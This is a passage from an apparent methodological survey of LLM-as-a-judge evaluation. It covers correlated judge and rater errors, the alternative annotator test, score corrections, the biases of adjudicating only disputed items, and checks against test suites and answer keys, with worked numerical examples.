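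All these calculations assume that errors are independent. In the example with two raters, this means both are wrong on about 6% of items. Suppose they are both wrong on 12.5%, perhaps because the same confident answers fool them. Each rater is still right 75% of the time, but they now agree with each other on 75% of items instead of 62.5%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 78% for the judge and 85% for the raters, when the true figures are 90% and 75%. It also implies that the rater is wrong in 38% of disputes, when the true share is 75%.

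Errors that the judge shares with the raters distort the result in the other direction. If such errors raise the judge's agreement with each rater from 70% to 74%, its estimated accuracy rises from 90% to 98%. Calculating the three accuracies uses all three agreement rates, so no data are left to test the assumption. Larger violations can produce an impossible accuracy above 100%, but neither of these examples does.

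Differences in item difficulty are enough to violate the assumption. Suppose all three parties are right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Even if their errors are independent within each group, every pair agrees on 70.5% of items overall. The formula then gives each party an accuracy of 82% instead of the true 75%.

The same caution applies to the MT-bench study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time and experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. From these rates, the formula would put GPT-4's accuracy at 94% and the experts' at 89%. Even on questions that had a right answer, both estimates would be too high if GPT-4 and the experts shared a preference for longer answers.

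### Why a panel of models is not independent

Using several language models as the extra judges is cheap, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles*, two judges from different companies, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each agreed with native speakers about as well as native speakers agreed with each other, so their high agreement with people did not mean their errors were independent.

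A standard way to express the loss is to ask how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) both used this formula. Hossain and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. Their ten judges were five small open-weight models, each given two prompts. Kohli had judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their labels with the majority of 100 human labels per item.

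| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If we treated them as the three parties in the formula, it would put their accuracy at about 97%, which implies an error rate less than half the measured one. Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve this. On RewardBench, errors correlated about as strongly between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini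 models (0.40).

The correlation between strong and weak judges was much lower, at only 0.07, so adding the five weaker judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so a more independent panel is not necessarily more accurate.

Even unanimous agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than it appears, because their errors are correlated. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it about 99.99% of the time. Combining the judges' labels with Dawid and Skene's method matched the human majority on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple vote, although the method did slightly better than the vote on another dataset. Human raters'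 errors were also correlated, but less so, and ten human labels carried about as much information as four to six independent ones.

Some of these "shared errors" may be mistakes in the reference labels, since every judge that is right about a mislabeled item appears to be wrong. Suppose several judges are each 95% accurate with independent errors, but 4% of the reference labels are wrong. The judges would appear to be 91% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges already disagreed with the labels on more than a third of the pairs, so a few more wrong labels would matter less than they would for judges that are right more than 90% of the time. Measuring whether judges make independent errors therefore requires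 labels that are more reliable than the judges.

Disagreement within a panel of model judges is more useful than agreement. In *CulturalRiddles*, two native speakers disagreed about whether an answer was correct 27% of the time when the two judges disagreed, and about 3% of the time when the judges agreed. A split between judges is therefore a good reason to have people look at an item more carefully.

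### What the alternative annotator test establishes

Many developers only need to know whether a model can replace one of the people labeling their data. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, is a statistical procedure for deciding this:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
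2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person matches the remaining people better.
3. The researcher calculates how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge "wins" if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human labor.
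4. The researcher repeats this for each person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd raters. With an allowance above 0.3, nearly all the models that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on nearly every dataset, and with one below 0.05 nearly all of them failed. At the suggested values, on nine of the ten datasets at least one of six models passed with some prompt, but none passed on the MT-bench labels with the basic prompt.

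A judge that passes agrees with a particular group of people about as well as another member of the group would, after the allowance. This is more informative than a bare agreement rate because it compares the judge with each person and accounts for sampling error. Passing doesn't show that the judge or the group is right. Calderon and colleagues assume that no gold labels are available and use the group's answers instead. They also prove that, for tasks with distinct categories, a judge gets the best possible score by predicting the group's majority vote, even when the majority is wrong.

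A perfect judge can therefore fail the test. Suppose three experts label 100 items, and all three make the same mistake on 30 of them because the answers are misleading. Measured against the other two experts' labels, a perfect judge does at least as well as the left-out expert on 70 items, while the left-out expert does at least as well as the judge on all 100. The gap between these shares, 0.70 and 1.00, is larger than the allowance of 0.2, so the perfect judge fails, whereas a judge that repeated all 30 mistakes would pass.

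The test works much better when people's errors are independent. Calderon and colleagues simulated this case and found that the more accurate a model was relative to the human raters, the fewer items it needed to pass. They warn that a model may also pass because the raters are poor, and advise researchers to report how well the raters agree with each other. Low agreement would expose careless raters, but not raters who consistently share a mistake. Another version of the test uses a single trusted expert's labels as the reference and checks whether the judge or cheaper raters match them better. This helps to the extent that the expert avoids the group's mistakes.

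*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups. A pass means the model preserves whatever the human labels have in common, including shared mistakes.

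### Correcting a judge's scores

A developer may care less about individual disputes than about an overall score, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. If we know how often the judge makes each kind of error, we can correct this score without finding out which labels were wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a formula to make this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

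The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge's pass rate is:

pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

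If half of the answers are correct, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% of them, and the formula recovers the true rate, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%. The same judge would give a model that is right 90% of the time a score of 84%. So an imperfect judge can make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse, which narrows the gap between them.

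Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration set, a sample of answers with both the judge's labels and "true" labels. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, using users' votes as the true labels and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction removed most of the bias in the estimated win rates of six models. But the corrected estimates were not very precise, with 95% confidence intervals 18 to 27 points wide. The method also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the test, which may not be true if the answers in one are longer than in the other.

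In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use a small calibration set to estimate the judge's error rates and the tested model's failure rate together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This method reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. Like Lee and colleagues, they treat the human labels as the truth.

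When those labels are wrong, the correction moves the score toward the raters' mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and a perfect judge passes exactly that half. The calibration raters pass all the correct answers, but confident wording leads them to pass a fifth of the incorrect ones too, so they pass 60% overall. Measured against their labels, the perfect judge has a specificity of 1 but a sensitivity of 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. The corrected score is 0.50 / 0.83 = 60%, so the correction has replaced the judge's accurate score of 50% with the score the raters would have given.

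Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. Lee and colleagues define accuracy as what humans would judge correct, and a developer who wants to predict Chatbot Arena votes should correct the judge's scores toward those votes. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these voters favor replies that agree with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. If a judge gave such replies lower scores, the correction would push a flattering model's win rate back up.

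The ceiling on agreement also affects whether the correction is worth using. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction gives a more precise estimate than scoring the model directly with the same number of human labels. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. But if users pick the better answer only 75% of the time, even a perfect judge would score about 75% against their votes and fall below that threshold.

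## What happens when disputed cases are judged again?

Adjudicators reread disputed items and decide which label was right, which agreement rates can't show. In studies of several datasets, the share of disputes in which they backed the judge over the original label ranged from 7% to 92%. The studies differed in who adjudicated, what the adjudicators could see and where the original labels came from, which probably explains much of the range.

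### Disputes read by someone new

The largest of these studies comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems. In 2024, one of its tasks asked systems to answer questions and cite sources for each sentence. Human assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support. GPT-4o did the same task. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found that GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs.

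They then drew a random sample of disputed pairs, up to 15 per topic, and had an independent reader label them from scratch. The reader agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disputes and with the original assessor on 31%. On the remaining 18%, the reader disagreed with both and chose the third available label.

One disputed sentence stated that a singer and her boyfriend were both 19 when they dated, so the romance was age-appropriate. The cited passage gives the same ages and makes the same comment about the romance, but the assessor chose "no support." Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Assessors also sometimes chose "full support" when the passage offered none, perhaps because they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o's mistakes included overlooking the end of a sentence and choosing "partial support" just because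 the sentence and the passage shared a theme.

The new reader's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. These values can't be compared with the kappas that researchers usually report, because the sample leaves out every pair on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, including most of the easy ones. On each remaining pair, the new reader could match at most one of them. The gap between the two kappas is still informative. A kappa near zero means that the new reader matched the assessors about as often as expected by chance, so on these pairs the assessor's label was almost no guide to the new reader's choice.

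Some of these disputes may not involve a mistake. In the full sample of 537 disputes, which included some from a second part of the study, the new reader chose "full support" for half the pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half, and the assessors chose "no support" for 47%. They may have applied different standards for how much a passage must contain to count as support. With only one new reader, we can't tell whether that person was more careful than the assessors or just more lenient. Llama 3.1 405B, a second language model, agreed with GPT-4o even more often than the new reader did, but language models share so many errors that this adds little evidence that GPT-4o was right.

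In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 items from each of four datasets that ask whether a generated text is consistent with a source. Four models labeled every item with four prompts, and the researchers averaged the models' probabilities to get one verdict per item. Two of the paper's authors, who knew the task well, then labeled the items on which this verdict differed from the original label. They worked separately and in random order, without seeing either label, and then discussed the items on which they disagreed.

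In one dispute, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The generated text also said she was the nominee in 2016, but its label in the dataset was "inconsistent" with the source. The models judged it consistent, and the adjudicators agreed.

The reported percentages imply that the original label was wrong in 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%. The share was 28% in a dataset of paraphrases and 62% in a dataset of dialogues. If the adjudicators were right, the models were wrong in slightly more than half of the disputes, so the original labels were slightly more accurate overall. Still, judging the disputes again revealed wrong labels on 6–21% of the items in each dataset.

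The models' confidence helped identify which disputes were worth checking. When the models put more than 95% probability on a label that contradicted the original, the original was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Two of the four models were small even for 2024, so current models might be right in more of the disputes.

### What adjudicators can see

An adjudicator who sees the judge's label or reasoning may defer to it. Raters in the MT-bench study, for example, were willing to change their vote in about a third of cases after reading GPT-4's reasoning.

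On 14 further TREC topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label, but no reasoning for it, before choosing their own. They agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% on the topics where they hadn't seen it. This is only a rough measure of the label's influence, because the difference in topics may explain some of the increase. Some of that influence may also have been helpful, for example by prompting an assessor to look again for a sentence they had missed. When the assessors saw GPT-4o's label and still disagreed with it, the new reader matched GPT-4o in 52% of cases and the assessor in 37%.

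In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval, for hallucinations, meaning content that the article doesn't support. Each model had to give a reason and quote any unsupported words. When the two models and the dataset label did not all agree, two of the paper's authors adjudicated, and they could see the label and both models' reasons. When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%).

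These rates are much higher than the 46% in the study by Nahum and colleagues, but the models were newer and the rates cover only disputes in which two models agreed. The models' reasons may also have influenced the adjudicators. Sorting all 141 adjudicated summaries by whether a model had argued that something was unsupported gives a striking pattern:

| Who reported a hallucination | Summaries | Adjudicators confirmed it |
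|---|---|---|
| At least one model, with a reason and a quotation | 101 | 94 (93%) |
| Only the dataset label, with no reason | 40 | 13 (33%) |

It made little difference which model reported the problem, or whether the other model disagreed. A model's reason, with a quotation, could help an adjudicator find a real mistake that the original annotators overlooked, or persuade the adjudicator to count a harmless paraphrase as a mistake. SummEval counts a summary as consistent only if three experts all gave it the top score. Both models reported a hallucination in 34 such summaries, and the adjudicators confirmed all 34. Either three experts had missed a problem every time, or the adjudicators were too easy to convince. To find out which, other adjudicators would have to read the same summaries without the models' reasons.

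The rule for settling ties also favored the models. When the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the outcome was decided by a majority of five labels, one from each adjudicator, one from each model and one from the dataset. If both models' labels differed from the dataset's, the adjudicators' split added one vote to each side, and the models' label prevailed three to two. The adjudicators initially disagreed on 12% of the QAGS-C summaries and 17% of the SummEval ones, though discussion may have resolved most of these.

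### Whether a rater made the label

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, ran a more careful audit. They compared two judges, GPT-6 Astra and a much cheaper commercial model called JEV, on 990 items from three benchmarks. The judges' verdicts and the benchmark labels divided the items into three groups:

- On 108 items, exactly one judge matched the label.
- On 55 items, neither judge matched it.
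- On the other 827 items, both judges matched it. The researchers took 20 of these as controls.

A member of the research team labeled all 183 selected items without seeing the benchmark labels, the judges' verdicts or each item's group. When an item had two responses, a program randomized their order. The annotator could use reference works, calculators and code, but not a language model. The annotator could also answer that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that it was impossible to tell. The table covers the 55 items on which both judges disagreed with the benchmark label, and it counts all three of those answers as undecided.

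| Benchmark | Source of the label | Backed the judges | Backed the label | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | How the answer was made | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| RewardBench | Mixed | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | A known correct answer | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Although the HaluEval results favor the judges, they don't show how judges compare with human raters, because no rater produced the labels. This part of HaluEval pairs the correct answer to each question with one that a language model wrote to be wrong, and the label records which is which. In 23 of the 24 cases, the evidence supported the supposedly wrong answer. The model had failed to write a false answer, and no rater had checked. These cases do show that HaluEval contains wrong labels.

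RewardBench combines data from many sources, and some of its examples pair a working program with a buggy one. A judge that is right when the RewardBench label is wrong therefore hasn't necessarily caught a human rater's error. By contrast, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with labels from people who had read the same passages, so disagreements between GPT-4o and those labels bear directly on rater error.

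On the 69 JudgeBench items that divided the two judges, the annotator confirmed the benchmark's label 57 times, contradicted it once and was undecided 11 times. JEV was on the losing side in nearly all of these disputes, many of which depended on reasoning, code or math.

Some of the errors that language models appear to share may be errors in the labels. In the audit, when both judges contradicted a HaluEval label, they were nearly always right. On JudgeBench, they were rarely clearly right, and most of the disputed items had no single defensible answer. So when judges unanimously contradict a label, we can't assume the label is wrong without knowing how reliable that benchmark's labels are.

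Wrong labels can change which judge scores higher. By the original labels, JEV was right on 87.5% of the 240 HaluEval answers and GPT-6 Astra on 86.7%. After the researchers substituted the annotator's decisions, JEV was right on 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra on 98.3%.

The audit's main weakness is that it relied on one person's judgment. The researchers had planned for a second person to label every item, but used another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead. Fable and the annotator differed on 39 items, and one of the paper's authors decided those. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Fable may share weaknesses with the judges under study. If Fable and the annotator made the same mistake, nobody looked at the item again. The two also agreed much less on RewardBench (kappa 0.29) than on JudgeBench (0.74), so the RewardBench results depend more on who labeled the items.

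### Errors that nobody disputes

Nahum et al. and Atasoy et al. corrected the disputed labels and then recalculated the models' accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% on the four datasets Nahum et al. studied, and Gemini's rose from 88% to 96% on QAGS-C. But both teams left the undisputed labels unchanged, which assumes that models and raters are always right when they agree.

Suppose raters and a judge each give one of two labels to 1,000 items. The raters are wrong on 200 items and the judge is wrong on 150, including 80 that both get wrong.

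| | Items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 730 |
| Only the raters wrong | 120 |
| Only the judge wrong | 70 |
| Both wrong | 80 |

Perfect adjudicators would decide 120 of the 190 disputes for the judge and 70 for the raters. If we then count all 810 agreed labels as correct, the judge appears to be right on 810 + 120 = 930 items and the raters on 810 + 70 = 880. Their true scores are 850 and 800. Adjudicating only the disputes makes both look eight percentage points more accurate than they are, because the 80 items they both got wrong are counted as correct.

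The five-point difference between the judge and the raters is the same either way, so reliably adjudicating the disputes is enough to show which is more accurate on these items, and by how many points. But it exaggerates the judge's relative advantage. The judge appears to make 42% fewer errors than the raters, when it really makes 25% fewer.

Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. A laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one, then gives a third test only to patients for whom the first two disagree. In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998), Lipman and Astles calculated the resulting bias and found that it usually makes the new test look better than it is. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically advise against the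 method for this reason.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also advises against it. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients, in which a new test and an old one disagree on nine. An accurate third test sides with the new one on eight of these. Correcting only those results makes the new test appear to miss just one of 46 patients who have the disease. In fact, 51 patients have it and the new test misses seven. The correction overlooks six of those patients because the old test missed them too.

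The FDA points out that flipping a coin to resolve each dispute also raises the apparent agreement, because a disputed result can become an agreed one but never the reverse. In the example with 1,000 items, coin flips would raise the judge's score from 81% to about 90%. A rise in accuracy after adjudication is therefore not evidence that the adjudicators were right.

Some medical researchers already report disputed results more cautiously. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new test on 55 of 86 disputed results and with the older test on 31. The researchers reported these numbers but did not change any results, because they had used the third test only where the first two disagreed and it could also be wrong.

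The solution is to check some of the agreed items as well. In the example, the judge and the raters are both wrong on about 10% of the 810 agreed items, so a random sample of 100 would contain about ten errors. The judge's accuracy is then:

accuracy = (D × d + A × a) / (D + A)

The judge's accuracy is (D × d + A × a) / (D + A), where D is the number of disputes, d is the share of disputes that the adjudicators decided for the judge, A is the number of agreed items, and a is the share of sampled agreed items that the adjudicators confirmed. This gives (190 × 0.63 + 810 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 85%. The same formula gives the raters' accuracy if d is instead the share of disputes that the adjudicators decided for the raters.

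The margin of error is about five points either way with 100 agreed items and about two with 400. The 20 controls that Li and colleagues used were too few for this purpose. The annotator confirmed 18 of the labels, was undecided on two and contradicted none. But if 14% of such labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no wrong labels about one time in 20. More than 100 of the 827 items on which both judges matched the label could therefore be mislabeled.

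The same uncertainty affects Gemini's 96% on QAGS-C. If just 5% of the 194 undisputed labels are wrong, its true accuracy is 92%.

### How to adjudicate disputes

The weaknesses of these studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Before anyone labels an item, write down the instructions, the number of items, the treatment of undecided cases and the way to settle disagreements between adjudicators.
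2. Select all the disputes, or a random sample of them, and add a random sample of items on which the judge and the raters agree.
3. Remove the original labels, the judge's reasoning and the names of the models that wrote the answers. Shuffle the items, and randomize which answer comes first in each pair.
4. Have at least two qualified people judge every item separately. Give them time and reference material, and let them answer that both options are acceptable, that neither is or that they can't tell.
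5. Record these initial decisions before the adjudicators discuss their disagreements. If they still disagree, ask another qualified person who hasn't seen the labels.
6. Estimate accuracy with the formula above, so that the agreed items count in proportion to their number.

Mixing in agreed items also means that adjudicators can't assume an item is disputed. If they knew it was, they would have reason to expect a mistake and might look harder for one than the original raters did.

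Writing the rules down in advance makes it harder to choose, even unconsciously, rules that favor a particular result. Li and colleagues did this and published a log of later changes, from which readers can learn that a language model replaced the second person. Choosing which disputes to judge again also needs a rule. Atasoy and colleagues adjudicated the first 100 of SummEval's 242 disputes and assumed that the other 142 would turn out the same way. The first 100 may differ from the rest, for example if the dataset groups summaries by article or by the system that wrote them, whereas a random sample would support a reasonable estimate.

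Undecided cases can greatly affect the result. Of the 15 JudgeBench items on which both judges opposed the label, the annotator sided with the judges on one, with the label on four and with neither on ten. If the undecided items are left out, the annotator sided with the judges 20% of the time, but on only five items. Forcing the annotator to choose could have produced any figure from 7% to 73%. For medical tests with unclear results, the FDA similarly recommends calculating the result twice, counting the unclear cases first one way and then the other. If the conclusion changes, the adjudication hasn't settled the question. Some of the undecided items may also have two good answers, in which case neither the judge nor the rater made a mistake.

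Using two adjudicators shows how much the outcome depends on the adjudicator. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two experts agreed on 76% of the items they labeled (kappa 0.49) before discussing their disagreements, and on 93% (kappa 0.85) afterwards. Discussion usually produced a decision, but the 76% is a better guide to how often another expert would have reached the same decision alone.

The judge under evaluation should not have a vote. The FDA warns against comparing a test with a reference that includes the test's own results, because this makes the test look better. The five-way vote that Atasoy and colleagues used has this problem. Asking the judge or the original raters again doesn't replace adjudication, because it exposes only random mistakes.

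The procedure still depends on adjudicators who can recognize the right answer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters are wrong in 120 of 190 disputes and the judge is wrong in the other 70. An adjudicator who makes random mistakes on a fifth of the items will side with the judge in about 110 disputes, or 58%, which is close to the true 63%. An adjudicator who makes no random mistakes but is misled by half of the answers that fooled the raters will side with the judge in only 60 disputes, or 32%, and wrongly conclude that the raters are more accurate.

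Hiding the labels doesn't protect against this, because the adjudicator still reads the misleading answer. Adding more adjudicators with the same weakness won't help either.

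## When can a checked outcome settle the dispute?

Running a program's tests shows whether it passes them, however confidently worded the accompanying explanation is. A checked outcome like this doesn't depend on the judge or the rater, so it can expose a mistake that every adjudicator would miss. It is also often practical to check every item this way, including those on which the judge and the rater agree, which can reveal errors they share.

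A test suite shows that a program gives the right output for the inputs someone thought to test. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof and so shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. An answer key shows only whether the final answer matches the key, which may be wrong.

If the judge and the rater disagree about which of two answers is correct, and exactly one answer passes the check, the outcome shows whether the judge or the rater was wrong. If both answers pass or both fail, the check can't settle the dispute.

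### Pairs with one correct answer

*JudgeBench* consists of pairs of answers in which exactly one passes a correctness check. Its premise is that crowd raters usually lack the expertise and time to check a long calculation or a program.

JudgeBench took difficult questions from datasets that already had an answer key or a test suite. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program graded the answers. JudgeBench kept the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, they are similar in style, which gives a judge fewer superficial clues. The program sometimes rejected correct answers over their formatting, so GPT-4o-mini also graded every answer, and JudgeBench discarded those on which the two grades differed. This left 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning,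 56 on math and 42 on coding.

Each judge evaluates every pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that picks a response at random and keeps that choice in both orders would score 50% on average, but one that guesses separately for each order would score 25%, because both guesses must be correct.

Li and colleagues tested newer judges on the same pairs in 2026, but their main scores use only one order.

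| Judge | Score | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Two |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Two |
| o1-preview | 75.4% | Two |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | One |
| JEV | 78.6% | One |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | One |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | One |

The first three scores date from 2024, when o1-preview was the strongest judge. The difference in scoring matters little for GPT-6 Astra. It changed its verdict on only 0.9% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so it would score at least 92% under the stricter rule. JEV was right in both orders on 74.0% of pairs. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same position in both orders on 99 of the 350 pairs, so its score would fall to roughly 50%.

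GPT-6 Astra did about as well in a later test on 170 *JudgeBench* pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring 94.7%. On 400 pairs from PPE, another benchmark with verified answers, it scored 88.2%. All these questions come from public datasets, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. Some of GPT-6 Astra's 24 apparent errors on the original pairs may be label errors, since the blinded audit by Li and colleagues found several pairs with no single defensible answer.

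These scores show how often judges are wrong, but not whether human raters would do better on the same pairs.

### Where outcomes show that the judge is wrong

Li and colleagues grouped the items from several benchmarks by skill and found that JEV did worse than GPT-6 Astra mainly on items where the judge had to work something out, not just read carefully.

| What the judge assesses | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
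|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Code | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| Math | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

The same difference appears within coding. When the bug was visible in the text, both judges were right at least 99% of the time. On programming-contest problems, where the judge has to trace what the program does, JEV was right 76.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. JEV returns a verdict and probabilities without writing out its reasoning, which may be why it is less accurate on these problems. So if a judge like JEV disagrees with a rater about a program, it makes sense to run the program before asking another person to read it.

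A judge is also unreliable on questions it can't answer itself. In *JudgeBench*, GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems when asked directly and chose the correct answer in 56.6% of the pairs. But it was better at judging math than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%), and worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%).

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a reference solution helps model judges. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, most of them about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each answer with access to a correct solution written by a person. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict, then asked the model judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the analysts.

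| | No reference | GPT-4o's own solution | Human-written solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

When given a correct solution, GPT-4o agreed with the analysts far more often on the questions it had answered incorrectly, which suggests that most of its earlier disagreements were its own mistakes. But the analysts saw the same solution, so an error in it could have raised agreement by misleading both them and the judge. Krumdick and colleagues reduced this risk by having each finance solution verified at least twice.

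A reference solution's correctness matters more than who wrote it. GPT-4o's solutions worked nearly as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. Slightly wrong solutions led judges to reject correct answers and could be worse than no solution. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference solutions for math and reasoning in MT-bench were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

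GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges can answer more of these questions themselves. But the same problem is likely to recur on questions too hard for them.

### Wrong answers with more detail

Judges can also prefer a wrong answer because it is more detailed. RM-Bench tests this with three versions of both the better and the worse answer to each prompt: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Li and colleagues compared every combination for 500 prompts.

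| Judge | Same style | Worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| JEV | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (a reward model) | 87.3% | 70.6% |

The underlying answers are meant to stay the same, so style probably accounts for most of the drop. Many human raters also favor longer answers, so JEV and a rater could easily both pick the wrong answer.

But some of these apparent errors may be reasonable choices, because a detailed answer with a small flaw can be more useful than a very short answer without one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that RM-Bench's pairs of concise "correct" and detailed "incorrect" answers are a frequent source of doubtful labels. This is less of a concern in math, where an error usually matters more than brevity. JEV's math accuracy fell from 80.1% to 73.2% when the wrong answer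 was more elaborate, while GPT-6 Astra's stayed at about 96%.

### When there is nothing to check against

For some disputes, nobody has yet established who is wrong. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 answers to general requests, half of which human annotators had labeled as containing hallucinations. The judges saw only the request and the answer, with no source to check against. JEV matched 53.5% of the human labels, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%, where guessing would match about half. Yet the judges gave their own verdicts an average probability of 91–96%.

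Li and colleagues conclude that none of these judges is usable on such text. They may be right, but agreement could also be this low if the annotators were often wrong. Nobody adjudicated these items, and they have no answer key.

The items come from HaluEval, but we can learn little about them from the earlier audit of that benchmark, because it covered labels that no rater had made. To settle the dispute, someone would have to break each answer into factual claims and look them up. Even then, some claims might be too vague to check.

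### Errors in tests and answer keys

An error in a check can cause the very dispute that the check appears to settle. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review apparent model errors on six benchmarks. Each case had one of three causes: the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference solution was flawed. On the three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, the model was wrong in only four of 152 cases.

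One problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference solution was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no credit.

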